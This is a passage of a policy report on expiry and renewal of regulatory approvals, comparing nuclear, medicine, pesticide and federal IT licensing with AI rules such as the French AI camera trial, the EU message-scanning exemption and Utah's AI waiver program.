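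Licensing each release would bring companies back to the regulator often, because every new model would need its own approval. But a company might keep selling access to an old model for years to customers who had built products on it, and without an expiry date on the approval, nobody would have to examine that model again. The competing FRONTIER Act has a similar gap. According to *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, the July 2026 text would have developers publish a report for each "new or substantially modified" model, so a model that stays the same would not need another.

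Since none of these AI approvals has been through a renewal with a hard stop, the best evidence comes from older kinds of license.

### Nuclear reactors

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses power reactors for up to 40 years and can renew a license for 20 years at a time. It has renewed the licenses of more than 90 reactors since 2000 and has not refused a renewal. A few owners withdrew their applications. The owner of Crystal River in Florida did so when it closed the plant in 2013. The owner of Diablo Canyon in California withdrew in 2018 and applied again in 2023.

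That record is weak evidence of automatic approval, since even the careful reviewer in the earlier example would have about a one-in-five chance of approving all 90 applications. Reactors on the same site usually share a review, so there were fewer than 90 separate decisions. Some owners also drop out early. The Yankee Rowe plant in Massachusetts was meant to be a test case for renewal, but its owner closed it permanently in 1992 after regulators questioned whether its aging reactor vessel was still safe.

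The nuclear regulator can undo a renewal. By 2020 it had approved operation for up to 80 years at the Turkey Point and Peach Bottom plants. In 2022 it decided that the environmental review behind those approvals had covered only a first renewal, and it made the end dates 20 years earlier until staff had done the missing work. No reactor had to shut down, because the earlier terms still had about ten years to run. Finishing a review well before the expiry date leaves time to correct any mistakes in it.

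Terms this long do not suit AI. A reactor changes little in 40 years, and reviewers mainly check whether its parts have aged safely before renewing its license. An AI model's files do not wear out, but its risks change as people find new uses for it and new ways around its safeguards, or when the developer modifies it. A reactor renewal review also takes about 18 months, and in that time an AI developer will usually have replaced the model.

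The nuclear rules on changes between renewals are more useful. A plant's owner can make a change without permission if it passes a set of written tests, such as causing no more than a minimal increase in the likelihood of an accident. Other changes require a license amendment. The owner must keep a written evaluation of each change it makes without permission and send the regulator a summary at least every two years. An AI regulator could require the same, so that it could check the changes a developer had judged too small to report.

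### Medicines

The EU usually approves a new medicine for five years. Before the term ends, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) weighs the medicine's benefits and risks again using what doctors have learned from patients. If the medicine passes, its approval normally no longer expires, although the EU can require one more five-year renewal because of safety concerns. The company keeps sending safety reports, by default every six months for the first two years on sale, then yearly and eventually every three years.

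This makes sense for a product that stays the same, because five years of use reveals most of its common side effects. It suits AI much less well, because five years of experience with a chatbot would come from a series of different models, and results from the early ones would be of little use in judging the one on sale at renewal.

The EU's conditional approval, for medicines that patients need before the evidence is complete, is a closer match. It lasts one year at a time, and the company has to finish specified studies. The European Medicines Agency reviewed the scheme's first ten years, from 2006 to 2016. Of 30 medicines, 11 had moved to a standard approval, 17 were still conditional, and companies had withdrawn two for commercial reasons. The EU had not revoked or suspended any of the approvals.

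The EU later refused to renew some approvals. It conditionally approved Blenrep, a cancer medicine, in 2020, but ended the approval in early 2024 after a follow-up trial failed to show that Blenrep held back the disease longer than an existing treatment. It approved Blenrep again in 2025, for use in combination with other medicines, after new trials gave better results. A renewal rule should work this way: evidence is due by a certain point, the approval ends if the evidence disappoints, and better evidence can lead to a new approval.

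Refusing to renew an approval can take a long time. In September 2023, the EMA's experts recommended against renewing Translarna, a drug for a muscle-wasting disease. The Commission sent the question back to them and did not end the approval until March 2025, and the drug stayed on sale for those 18 months.

A regulator could approve an AI model on similar terms, perhaps for six months, on condition that the developer measures how often outsiders get past its safeguards. Such short approvals would be practical because many tests of a model take days or weeks, whereas a clinical trial takes years. The approval would have to end on its expiry date if the developer had not submitted the results. Otherwise, the developer could gain from delay, as a medicine company can.

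### Pesticides and medical devices

Pesticide Action Network Europe complained about pesticide approvals in 2018, and those approvals later came before the EU's General Court. In February 2025, the court ruled for the group and two others, Pollinis and Aurelia Stiftung. The court annulled the Commission's refusals to reconsider extensions it had granted for dimoxystrobin, boscalid and glyphosate while reviews ran late.

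The court held that an extension is a temporary exception, so the Commission cannot grant one automatically or systematically. It has to set the length case by case, based on how long the remaining work will take. It must also check whether the producer contributed to the delay, for example by supplying poor data. A producer that caused the delay cannot treat it as beyond its control.

Dimoxystrobin's approval was originally due to end in September 2016, but the Commission kept extending it until 2023, when the EU refused renewal. The chemical had stayed on the approved list for almost seven years past its original expiry date. The court's ruling came too late to affect this. By then, the disputed glyphosate extension had also ended, and the EU had renewed glyphosate's approval for ten years. The right to challenge extensions in court may discourage future ones, but it is a slow way to stop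 an extension already in force.

In December 2025 the European Commission proposed approving most pesticide ingredients without an end date. Certain groups would still need regular renewal, including ingredients the EU already wants to replace with safer alternatives. This would let reviewers focus on the most worrying chemicals, and the Commission can already reopen any approval when new evidence appears. However, someone would then have to make the case for a review. The producer would no longer have to submit up-to-date evidence by a fixed date, which is the main thing an expiry rule provides.

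In the same month, the Commission proposed a similar change for medical devices, whose certificates most resemble those in the AI Act. Notified bodies issue these certificates for up to five years, and the 2025 proposal would replace that limit with periodic reviews. When the EU tightened its device rules, more than 20,000 older certificates were due to expire by May 2024, but by October 2022 the notified bodies had issued fewer than 2,000 replacements. In 2023 the EU extended the deadline for companies that applied in time to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the risk of the device.

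The AI Act could have the same problem. AI CERTs reports that lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules partly because there was too little capacity to assess systems, and that many national authorities had not yet designated any notified bodies. If notified bodies issue many four-year certificates in late 2027, the renewals will all be due in late 2031. Article 44 sets only a maximum, so the bodies could vary the length of the first certificates, with the shortest for the riskiest systems. That would spread out the work and produce some evidence about renewals before 2031.

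### Continuous monitoring of government computers

US government computing may be the best comparison for AI, because its software also changes all the time. For many years, a senior official had to reauthorize each major federal computer system at least every three years. In 2010 the government's chief information officer told Congress that the State Department had spent $133 million over six years on 95,000 pages of review documents for some 150 systems, or about $1,400 a page. Much of that documentation was soon out of date.

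The State Department began scanning its computers every few days and giving each office a score for problems such as missing security updates. Its measured risk fell by about 90% in a year. By 2016, federal policy directed all agencies to move from fixed three-year approvals to "ongoing authorization", which needs no end date if the monitoring is good enough. An official still accepts responsibility for a system, but receives current security information at regular intervals. Events such as a major change, a serious incident or the arrival of a new official can also prompt a fresh decision.

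The 90% figure covers only what the scans measured. GAO found in 2011 that the scoring applied to Windows computers but not to other equipment on the network. Offices may also have concentrated on whatever raised their scores. Scanning for missing updates is easy because there is an agreed list of updates to check for. Nobody has an equally complete list of what can go wrong with an AI model, so continuous monitoring of a model will miss more.

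Monitoring also does not make anyone decide whether a system should stay authorized. A dashboard can show a problem for months while the responsible official does nothing and the system keeps its authorization. An agency could keep the benefits of monitoring and reduce this danger by ending the authorization unless the official signs a short statement every few months, based on the latest monitoring results. Because the evidence would already be collected, this would take much less work than the old three-year review.

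### Ending an approval when the model changes

For a product that changes every few weeks, it seems natural to end the approval when the product changes, but the rule has to specify which changes count. Requiring a new approval for every correction would overwhelm reviewers and discourage developers from fixing faults. Under M-25-21's sensible test, a modification is significant if it alters the AI's impact enough to make earlier evaluations, training or documentation misleading.

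The developer is usually the first to apply such a test, so how often a system is reviewed depends heavily on the developer's honesty. Suppose a system gets 12 updates a year and one in ten changes its risks materially. If the developer reports 80% of those, the reviewer sees the system about once a year (12 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.96), and a four-year end date hardly matters. If it reports only 10%, changes prompt a review about once every eight years, and the end date triggers most reviews.

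Small changes can also add up. If each monthly update makes a model 3% better at some dangerous task, no single update looks important, but after a year the model is about 43% better. The developer should therefore compare each update with the last fully assessed version, as in Anthropic's 2025 policy, rather than with the previous update.

Under a strict rule on changes, a developer might delay a safety improvement or keep selling an old version to avoid a new review. Approving a range of changes in advance reduces this problem. The AI Act already allows this for systems that continue to learn after release, as long as the provider described the changes in the original assessment. Developers could also release urgent safety fixes at once and have them reviewed afterward.

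Ending an approval when the model changes suits AI better than setting an expiry date several years away, but it cannot fully replace dates. It doesn't catch changes that a developer fails to report, or a model that stays the same while the conditions around it change. The approval could cover a named version and a stated range of changes. It would end when the developer goes outside that range, when a specified event such as a serious incident occurs, or after a year at most. A year is a guess, because no regulator has tried such a rule on these models. For the most capable ones, the six months in the EU code may be a better limit.

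An expiry date also works only if somebody can stop the model. A company that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off or limit who may use it. Once a developer has published a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), anyone can keep a copy. If the approval later lapsed, the developer might have to stop distributing the model, but existing copies would remain. A regulator should therefore treat approval of such a release as irreversible.

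## Temporary permissions for AI surveillance in France and the EU

Most approvals of AI systems are too new to have come up for renewal, but two European laws that permit AI surveillance have already expired. One let French police and transport companies use AI to watch crowds through security cameras. The other let messaging companies scan private messages in the EU for child sexual abuse material. Legislators later reinstated both, widening the powers in the French law and narrowing those in the EU law.

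### What the French law allowed

Before 2023, some French towns and transport companies used software that analyzes camera footage, although its legality was uncertain. A law of May 19, 2023, passed to prepare for the Paris Olympics, gave them a temporary legal basis. *Bilan de la mise en œuvre de la loi* (Dumont and de La Gontrie, 2025), a report for the French Senate's law committee, describes the law's terms.

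Police, fire services and the security staff of the railway company SNCF and the Paris transport operator RATP could run the software on live footage. They could use it only at and around sports, cultural and recreational events that faced a particular risk of terrorism or serious harm to people. The law banned face recognition and any link to other personal data. The software could raise an alert, but a person had to decide how to respond.

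The law contained two expiry rules, one for each deployment and one for the whole trial. Each deployment needed authorization from the prefect, who represents the national government locally. An authorization lasted up to a month and could be renewed. The trial was due to end on March 31, 2025, less than two years after it began, and an independent committee had to evaluate it.

### What the evaluation found

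Four organizations used the software: the Paris police, SNCF, RATP and the town of Cannes. By the committee's count, they deployed it 47 times, at about 30 events and 70 places, with about 800 cameras. The total cost was about €0.9 million. A government decree had listed eight things the software could look for, and the results varied widely.

| What the software looked for | How well it worked |
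|---|---|
| A person or vehicle in a forbidden area | Generally well |
| A person or vehicle going the wrong way | Generally well |
| Too many people in one place | Generally well |
| Sudden crowd movements | Uncertain, because there were very few alerts |
| Abandoned objects | Unevenly |
| Weapons | Unevenly, and only Cannes tried it |
| Fires | Very poorly |
| A person on the ground after a fall | Very poorly |

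The alerts led to only eight interventions in the field, about one for every six deployments. The Paris police made one and SNCF made seven, most of which involved people in forbidden areas.

Dumont and de La Gontrie argue that interventions are not the only measure of success. An alert may still have been useful if the operator checks the screen, sees that nothing is wrong and takes no action. This is a fair point, but it leaves the trial without a clear measure of its value.

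The trial's design also limited what anyone could learn from it. The interior ministry decided not to use drones or software that learns from footage as it runs. It selected three suppliers, but the four organizations used software from only two and could not choose between them. The software ran for 29 days during the Games but rarely for more than two or three days at other events. Paris also had so many police on the streets during the Games that the software could add little.

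Accuracy was also hard to measure. The Comité d'évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025) lists missed incidents among the things the committee struggled to count. To count the abandoned bags the software missed, somebody has to watch the footage in which it raised no alert. It can also be unclear whether an alert is false, for example when the software flags a bag whose owner has walked off to buy a coffee.

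Even with perfect records, rare incidents give imprecise results. If the software faces n real incidents of one kind, the margin of error on its detection rate is at most about

±1/√n

at the usual 95% confidence level. With 25 incidents, a measured rate of 60% could really be anywhere between about 40% and 80%. Getting the margin down to ten percentage points takes about 100 incidents, and 30 concerts and football matches are unlikely to include 100 fires. Testers could get around this by staging incidents, much as GAO planted fictitious applicants. An actor can lie down on a station platform 100 times in a few days.

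The committee was more definite about civil liberties, concluding that the trial, as it stood, did not infringe them in design or operation. France's data protection authority, the CNIL, carried out nine inspections and told the senators that users had generally kept to the purposes in the law. However, the committee found that the Paris police had published one authorization five days after the software started running.

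It also found that the public was poorly informed about the trial and had given very little feedback. The lack of complaints is therefore weak evidence that people accepted the cameras, since many may not have known that AI was analyzing the footage.

### How thin results led to an extension

Dumont and de La Gontrie concluded that the results were too limited and patchy to justify either making the system permanent or abandoning it. They proposed extending the trial, with better training and public information and a clearer evaluation. They also wanted to let users choose and adjust the software and to allow its use outside large events. The evaluation committee took no position on whether to abandon the system, extend the trial or make the system permanent, which it considered a political choice.

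Supporters had reasonable arguments for more time. SNCF has about 70,000 cameras and only a few dozen people to watch them, so software that directs their attention could be valuable. All four users wanted the system to become permanent or at least to continue. Their support is some evidence that it helped, but they got the benefits, while any loss of privacy fell on the people being filmed.

The campaign group La Quadrature du Net sees the trial as part of a strategy of small steps, in which each extension makes the technology more familiar without a real public debate about whether to have it. In *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026), the group also complains that officials have interpreted the security risks very broadly, and gives Taylor Swift concerts and the NRJ Music Awards as examples.

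An inconclusive evaluation leads to an extension only if the burden of proof falls on those who want the trial to end. That can keep a trial going for a long time. Suppose that each evaluation has a chance q of being inconclusive, and that every inconclusive one leads to another term. The trial then lasts an average of

1/(1 − q) terms.

If three evaluations in four are inconclusive and the trial is renewed after each of them, it will run for an average of four terms before an evaluation gives a clear answer. People who want the trial to continue therefore have little reason to run it in a way that could give one. Nothing suggests that French officials deliberately made the trial uninformative, and the Olympic timetable explains much of what went wrong. But the next evaluation could easily be inconclusive for the same reasons.

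Lawmakers can reduce this danger by deciding beforehand how many incidents the trial must include and what result would end each use. They can also judge each use separately. The French evaluation was inconclusive about the system as a whole, but it showed fairly clearly that the software was bad at detecting fires and falls. The government could drop those two uses and keep testing the others, instead of extending all of them because some results are uncertain.

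### From March 2025 to 2030

In March 2025, the French Parliament tried to extend the trial to 2027 through a bill on transport security. On April 24, the Constitutional Council, which checks whether laws comply with the constitution, removed the extension because it had too little to do with the original bill. The Council did not rule on whether the surveillance was acceptable. The trial's end date had already passed, so it no longer had a legal basis.

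The trial's expiry comes closest to a lapse by neglect, because nobody had decided that the trial should end. Lawmakers wanted it to continue, but they put the extension in the wrong bill and did so too late to try another before the deadline.

They then used a law on the 2030 Winter Olympics, which France will host, to revive the trial until the end of 2027. That law took until 2026 to pass, so the trial had no legal basis for at least nine months. The new end date was more than two years before the Games that were the reason for the extension, which made another extension likely.

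Within months, Article 50 of the RIPOST law, a security law that the Constitutional Council upheld almost entirely in the summer of 2026, extended the trial to 2030. Police can now also use the software around buildings and other public places that are particularly exposed to terrorism or serious violence, whether that exposure is permanent or due to exceptional circumstances. Each permit can last up to three months instead of one, and the authorities can renew it as long as the threat persists.

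Those two changes reinforce each other. If a railway station qualifies because it is permanently at risk, the condition for renewing its permit will always be met. La Quadrature du Net concludes that surveillance could become almost permanent in practice. That seems right unless prefects also check whether the software works. The renewal test is based only on the threat, so a prefect could renew a permit even if the software had missed every incident in the previous three months.

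A committee of deputies and senators removed an amendment that would have widened the scope further by legalizing similar software in supermarkets. La Quadrature du Net reports that many shops use such software anyway, although both the CNIL and France's highest administrative court have found it illegal.

Parliament also gave up the chance to learn from the current term by extending the trial more than a year before it was due to end. In September 2026, La Quadrature du Net was still asking whether the evaluation committee would return. The extension to 2030 therefore seems to rest mainly on evidence from the 2024 deployments, which the senators had found too limited.

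### The EU's exemption for scanning messages

In December 2020, the ePrivacy Directive, an EU law that protects the confidentiality of electronic communications, began to cover webmail and messaging apps because another EU law had changed the definition of a communications service. Some companies had been voluntarily scanning messages for child sexual abuse material, and the change left them without a clear legal basis for it. In July 2021, the EU gave them a temporary exemption while it worked on a permanent law.

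The companies use two main methods. The simpler one, hash matching, finds copies of known images and videos by turning each file into a digital signature and comparing it with the signatures of material that experts have verified. The other uses AI to look for patterns, such as signs in a conversation that an adult is trying to solicit a child. This can find abuse that nobody has reported, but its results are estimates, so they will be wrong more often.

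The European Commission proposed the permanent law in May 2022. Lawmakers had still not agreed on it in April 2024, when the EU extended the exemption to April 3, 2026 (Agence Europe, *EU Council definitively approves extension of temporary measures*, 2024). The extension was meant to last until the permanent law was in place, but the law was not ready by then either. On December 19, 2025, the Commission proposed extending the exemption by two more years, which gave lawmakers 15 weeks to agree before it expired.

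On March 11, 2026, the European Parliament voted 458 to 103, with 63 abstentions, to narrow the exemption and extend it only to August 2027. Its *Extension of the temporary derogation from the ePrivacy Directive* (2026) would have let companies scan everyone's messages only for known material. To look for new material or solicitation, they would have needed a concrete report about a particular case. They could not have scanned messages with end-to-end encryption, which only the sender and recipient can read.

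The Council, which represents national governments, wanted the Commission's extension unchanged. Its talks with the Parliament failed on March 16 (Agence Europe, *Interinstitutional negotiations on extending ePrivacy Directive derogation fail*, 2026). Ten days later the Parliament rejected the extension by 311 votes to 228, with 92 abstentions (Agence Europe, *Despite a last-ditch attempt by EPP group, European Parliament rejects extension*).

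Most members had not wanted the exemption to disappear altogether, since 458 had backed a narrower extension. Two weeks later, only 228 voted for the extension, so at least 230 of those 458 did not support it. The exemption lapsed by decision, but only because the Parliament and the Council each preferred no exemption to the other's terms.

### Scanning continued without the exemption

In the first gap, which began in December 2020, Facebook stopped scanning messages in the EU. Reports of online child abuse concerning the EU fell by about 58%, according to *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights* from NCMEC, the US center that collects these reports.

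In 2026, by contrast, the largest companies said they would continue voluntary action on their messaging services. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snap made this commitment in Microsoft's *Reaffirming our commitment to child safety* (2026), published as the exemption ended, and acknowledged that the lapse reduced the "legal certainty" they had relied on.

A Commission spokesperson said companies could no longer proactively look for abuse in private messages without a legal basis. But heise online's *Chat control* reports that an industry insider told Politico the lapse did not necessarily make scanning illegal. The companies risked fines and lawsuits by continuing to scan. They may have judged that stopping would harm them more, or they may have expected the exemption to return.

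The 58% fall is therefore a poor guide to what happened in 2026, because it followed a lapse in which a large company stopped scanning, and this time the largest companies said they would continue. The figure is also for reports, not children harmed or rescued. Patrick Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament who opposes the scanning, cites German police figures in which almost half of the reports from US companies were irrelevant to criminal prosecution. He also says that 99% of Meta's reports concern known material, so finding it does not stop ongoing abuse.

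Supporters reply that detection helps police identify victims and offenders and limits the spread of images that victims want removed. Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations into online child sexual abuse* reports that Europol's director expressed serious concern about the effect on investigations. Even if half of the reports are useless, the other half may contain cases that police would not otherwise find. Settling the dispute would require figures on how many investigations began with a report and what came of them.

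An auditor could correctly record in a register that the exemption lapsed on April 3, although the scanning seems to have continued. The auditor should record separately whether people stopped using the authority.

### How the exemption passed in July

After the Parliament rejected the proposal, many people considered it dead, but the Council revived it by sending its own version back for a second reading. At that stage, unlike at the first, the Council's text passes unless a majority of all members of the Parliament, present or not, votes to reject or amend it, which required 360 votes.

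On July 9, 314 members voted to reject the text, 276 voted against rejecting it, and 17 abstained. The European Parliament's *Combating child sexual abuse online* (2026) and its legislative record, the European Parliament's *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of the ePrivacy Directive*, give the same count. More members voted to reject the exemption than to keep it, but they were 46 votes short of the number needed to reject it.

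Another 112 members did not vote, according to EDRi's *The "Chat Control 1.0" saga* (2026), an account by a digital rights group that campaigned against the scanning. If they had split the same way as those who took part, rejection would have succeeded with about 372 votes. EDRi blames the timing. The largest conservative group used an urgent procedure to skip the committee stage and hold the vote at the last session before the summer break, when many members are away.

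Members then adopted an amendment that excluded messages with end-to-end encryption from the exemption. 276 members voted to reject the amended text, 286 voted against rejecting it, and 30 abstained. The narrower exemption therefore had slightly more supporters than opponents among those voting, unlike the original version.

Two other limits won clear majorities of those voting but fell just short of the required 360 votes. A ban on scanning for previously unknown material received 345, and a ban on scanning for solicitation received 346. The rule that saved the exemption also kept it broader than most of the members present wanted.

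As with the Commission's powers under the AI Act, an absence had the same effect as a vote to continue. But this exemption had expired three months earlier, while the Commission's powers have not lapsed. Treating silence as consent is harder to defend when it revives an expired permission than when it extends one still in force.

The Council accepted the Parliament's amendments on July 23. Hungary voted against and Belgium abstained (Council of the EU, *Outcome of the written procedure initiated by CM 3755/26*, 2026). The exemption applied again from July 31, after a 118-day gap, and now runs until April 3, 2028.

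### Why one permission grew and the other shrank

The EU lapse seems to have changed the terms by making the Council more willing to compromise. In March the Council had refused any changes. In July the French government called the encryption exclusion a serious concern but said it would accept the text so that alerts could resume. With the old exemption gone, governments that objected to the exclusion had to choose between a narrower exemption and a longer gap.

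They did not give up much. The exemption lasts until April 2028, as the Commission had proposed, and companies can still scan everyone's messages for new material and solicitation. It excludes end-to-end encrypted services such as WhatsApp and Signal, but companies cannot read those messages on their own servers anyway. The exclusion matters mainly because it also covers messages before encryption, so companies cannot use the exemption to scan them on a user's phone. The Council has also said that accepting the exclusion now does not settle its position on the permanent law (CADE's *Council of the EU approves interim rules to resume voluntary detection*).

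In France the lapse gave the critics no such leverage. The Constitutional Council had objected to the choice of bill, and a majority in Parliament still supported the surveillance. Once it found a suitable bill, that majority could set any terms the constitution allowed. A lapse helps those who want narrower terms only if they have enough votes to block the permission's return or amend its terms.

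| Date | What happened | Outcome | Reassessment first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, March 2025 | The trial ended, and the court removed its extension | Closest to a lapse by neglect | There was an evaluation, but it did not cause the lapse |
| France, 2026 | The Winter Olympics law restored the trial until the end of 2027 | Revival after a lapse | Partly, using the 2025 evaluation |
| France, summer 2026 | The RIPOST law widened the trial and extended it to 2030 | Renewal, apparently unreviewed | No sign of new evidence |
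| EU, April 2024 | Lawmakers added time because the permanent law was late | Bridging extension | Not yet |
| EU, April 2026 | The Parliament rejected an unchanged extension | Lapse by decision | Partly, since members had debated narrower terms |
| EU, July 2026 | A narrower exemption passed under an urgent procedure | Revival after a lapse | No new committee review |

Neither expiry rule fully held. Each ended the legal authority for a time, which is more than many expiry rules achieve, but new evidence had little to do with its return. The Parliament's work on narrower terms in March 2026 came closest to a reassessment in either case, and only part of that work survived.

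The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that works to remove child abuse images from the internet, objects that temporary laws make children's protection depend on repeated political decisions. The objection has merit, because a gap can harm people who have no say in the negotiations. But the exemption also lets companies search the messages of people who are not suspected of a crime, and its end date gave the Parliament a better chance to protect encrypted messages than it would otherwise have had.

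The new EU law should at least produce better evidence than the French trial did. European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026) requires companies to publish how many cases they found and how often each technology was wrong. National governments must report how many children they identified and how many offenders they convicted. Companies that were already using a technology without consulting the data protection authorities get eight months to do so, but only if they start within a month and cooperate. This transition period has a fixed end, unlike the open-ended arrangement that kept the Indian Point reactor running.

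The report's timing is a bigger problem. The Commission has 18 months to turn these figures into a report, so it is due at the end of January 2028, nine weeks before the exemption expires. In 2026, the Parliament and the Council failed to agree on an extension in 15 weeks. If the permanent law is still not ready, lawmakers will probably have to start negotiating the next extension before they have read the report, unless the Commission delivers it several months early.

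## Putting expiry dates on AI regulation

The French and EU laws permitted surveillance, so anyone who wanted it to continue had to get a new law passed. Many AI laws instead restrict an activity. When one expires, the activity becomes lawful again, and its opponents have to get a new law passed.

| What expires | What happens if nobody acts | Who gains from neglect |
|---|---|---|
| A permission, such as France's trial of AI cameras | The activity loses its legal basis | People the cameras would have filmed |
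| A restriction, such as California's ban on face recognition in police body cameras | The activity becomes lawful | Police forces that want to use it |
| A waiver, such as Utah's agreements with AI companies | The ordinary rule applies again | People the rule protects |

A missed renewal deadline is also more likely to be fixed when it ends a permission than when it ends a restriction. A company whose permit has ended may lose income the next morning, so it will call the regulator, and the mistake might be fixed within a week. When a restriction ends, often nothing visible happens that day, and the people it protected may not know they have lost anything, so the mistake might never be fixed.

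People who think governments should have to keep justifying their restrictions will see this as an advantage. That view is reasonable, but it assumes that the people a restriction protects can organize in time to defend it.

### California's ban on face recognition in body cameras

In 2019 California barred its police from using face recognition and other biometric surveillance with body cameras. The ban ran from January 1, 2020 to January 1, 2023. It seems to have had an effect before it began. According to the Tenth Amendment Center (2023), which campaigns against such surveillance, San Diego announced in December 2019 that it would shut down a large face recognition program.

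Before the ban expired, ACLU California Action, a civil liberties group that had sponsored it, backed a bill by Senator Steven Bradford to make it permanent. The bill did not become law, so the ban ended on schedule without its opponents having to pass a repeal.

Two more bills followed in 2023. Assemblymember Lori Wilson's bill would have restored the ban until 2034. Phil Ting, who had written the original ban, proposed a bill with no sunset clause. It would have let police connect body cameras to face recognition to identify people related to an investigation, according to Biometric Update's *California skeptic of facial recognition use by cops now sees an opportunity*. Government Technology's *California Hears Bid to Re-Ban Police Facial Recognition Tech* reports that Ting said there were "no safeguards" without the ban, and that several of his colleagues preferred limits on the technology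 to a new ban. Ting's bill failed on February 1, 2024 (CalMatters' *AB 642* (2023)), 13 months after the ban ended.

Ting's smaller request is what we would expect after a restriction lapses. While the ban was in force, police who wanted to use the technology needed the ban's supporters to agree to a change, but once it lapsed, those supporters had to persuade others to agree to a new restriction. But Ting may also have changed his mind about what the law should allow, and one legislator's bill is not much evidence.

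The lapse did not necessarily lead to face recognition in body cameras. According to the text of Wilson's bill, reproduced by LegiPlex (2023), Axon, the most prominent maker of body cameras, had rejected the idea because of the potential for errors and abuse. But Axon could drop this company policy without the legislature's approval.

### Utah's one-year AI law

Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act took effect in May 2024 and was due to expire in May 2025. It required people in licensed occupations, such as nurses and accountants, to tell customers when they were dealing with generative AI. The Act also created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can grant companies temporary waivers from state rules.

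Legislators amended the law with two bills in early 2025. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Revisions* (2025) only moved the repeal date, to July 1, 2027. It went from introduction to final passage in 11 days, according to the timeline in LegiPlex's *Artificial Intelligence Revisions* (2025). The other bill rewrote the disclosure duty so that, in licensed occupations, it applies to "high-risk" uses of AI, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Overview of Utah's 2025 Enacted AI Legislation* (2025) explains.

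So lawmakers did reconsider the disclosure duty before the deadline. They had very little evidence about the waivers, because the office had signed its first agreement less than four months earlier. A new program with a one-year term can come up for renewal before it has produced any results.

The rewriting also separated the two parts of the law. The Utah Legislature's *Repeal dates* (2025) applies the 2027 date to the chapter that contains the office and its waivers. The new disclosure duties are in another chapter, which is not on that list. If the legislature does nothing by July 2027, companies will apparently still have to disclose their use of AI, but nobody will be able to grant them new waivers. That would end the permissions and keep the restriction, the reverse of what happened in California.

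Some existing waivers could outlast the office. An agreement with Nolla Health, whose app prescribes acne creams, runs until October 5, 2027, 96 days after the repeal date. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), if a change in the law affects the agreement and the office requires an amendment, the existing terms continue until the parties sign it. Nolla might cite that clause to argue that its waiver survives, although a court could decide that an office cannot extend its own powers by contract. The legislature could settle the question by ending all waivers on the repeal date or setting a fixed period to wind them down.

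### What happened to Utah's waivers

Each Utah agreement waives a particular rule for one product for up to 12 months. A company that wants an extension must request it at least 30 days before the term ends, and the office must answer before the term ends. The Utah Legislature's *Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy Amendments* (2026) raised the limit on one-year extensions from one to two in May 2026, so a waiver can now last up to three years.

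Two agreements have ended without an extension, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Authorized AI Pilots*. ElizaChat's agreement, for an app that offers students emotional support, ended in November 2025. Dentacor's agreement, which let dental hygienists rely on an AI tool instead of a dentist's supervision for certain decisions, ended in May 2026. The list marks both as expired but gives no reason. The companies may not have asked for more time, or the office may have refused, and the difference matters for judging the expiry rule.

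ElizaChat may have stopped needing its waiver. The agreement helped shape a permanent Utah law on mental health chatbots, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Chatbots in Check*. The legislature passed the law within about four months of the agreement, so lawmakers probably learned more from negotiating the safeguards than from watching the app in use.

Doctronic's agreement, which had a one-year term ending October 24, 2026, was a harder test. The company's AI renews existing prescriptions for $4. Doctors were to check the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before anything was sent, then review the next 1,000 afterward. By July, Utah's medical board wanted the pilot stopped, according to *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (Constantin, 2026). The office had tightened the terms during the year. Originally, the whole pilot could advance after 250 prescriptions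 in total, but an amendment required 250 in each group and removed two drugs from the list.

The office had limited evidence on which to base a renewal. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) cites company data showing 2,317 refill requests from January through September, of which the AI completed fewer than 600. Doctronic says its AI agreed with doctors 97% of the time and that there were no adverse events. But if n cases produce no adverse events, the true rate could still be as high as about

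3/n

at the usual 95% confidence level. With 600 cases, that is one in 200. The pilot was also still in its first phase shortly before the term ended, so a doctor had to authorize every request. The results therefore show how safe the AI was with a doctor checking it, which is not the arrangement the company ultimately wants.

There was even less evidence of benefit. About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* said that most measures of benefit would come in later phases, which the pilot had not reached by the expiry date.

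The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes any continuation as a decision the office would have to make, rather than "an automatic renewal". Nonalgorithmic still described the service as available in November, which suggests that the office extended the agreement. The Utah Administrative Code's *Regulatory Mitigation* (2025) lists how much more the office could learn as one factor it may consider. That favors a pilot with unclear results, because the office has the most left to learn from it. The same reasoning kept the French camera trial going, but Utah's three-year limit prevents a waiver from continuing that way indefinitely.

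Doctronic also lost more than two months of its term, which began when the parties signed, because the service didn't open until January. Nolla's 12 months began when its product became available, which gives the office a full year of data. But a term that starts at launch can leave a signed agreement unused. Legion Health, which plans to refill psychiatric medicines, signed in March 2026 and had not started by October. If it changes its software before launch, the office should review the product again first.

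A newer agreement limits renewals for each patient. Initially, August AI can refill a medicine no more than three times in a row before the patient has to see a human provider. This works much like a cap on token refreshes, except that the provider has a medical reason to look closely.

Agreements with two hospital systems are weaker. Each lets the hospital system propose a series of pilots, and a complete request to move a pilot to its next phase counts as approved if the office doesn't answer within 30 business days. Later phases usually involve less human checking, so an AI system could end up with less supervision because the office was too busy to respond. The office had not approved any pilots under these agreements by October 2026, so it still has time to remove the automatic approval.

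### Federal waivers that would be hard to refuse

Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act, introduced in September 2025, would create similar waivers from federal rules and put the program under the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. The text in AGORA's *S 2750 SANDBOX Act 2025* (2025) differs from Utah's law in several ways.

| | Utah | SANDBOX Act |
|---|---|---|
| First term | Up to 1 year | 2 years |
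| Extensions | Up to two, of 1 year each | Up to four, of 2 years each |
| Longest total | 3 years | 10 years |
| If the responsible agency ignores an application | No waiver, because the agency must sign | The director presumes the agency doesn't object |
| At renewal | The office can refuse for any lawful reason | The director must renew, with two exceptions |

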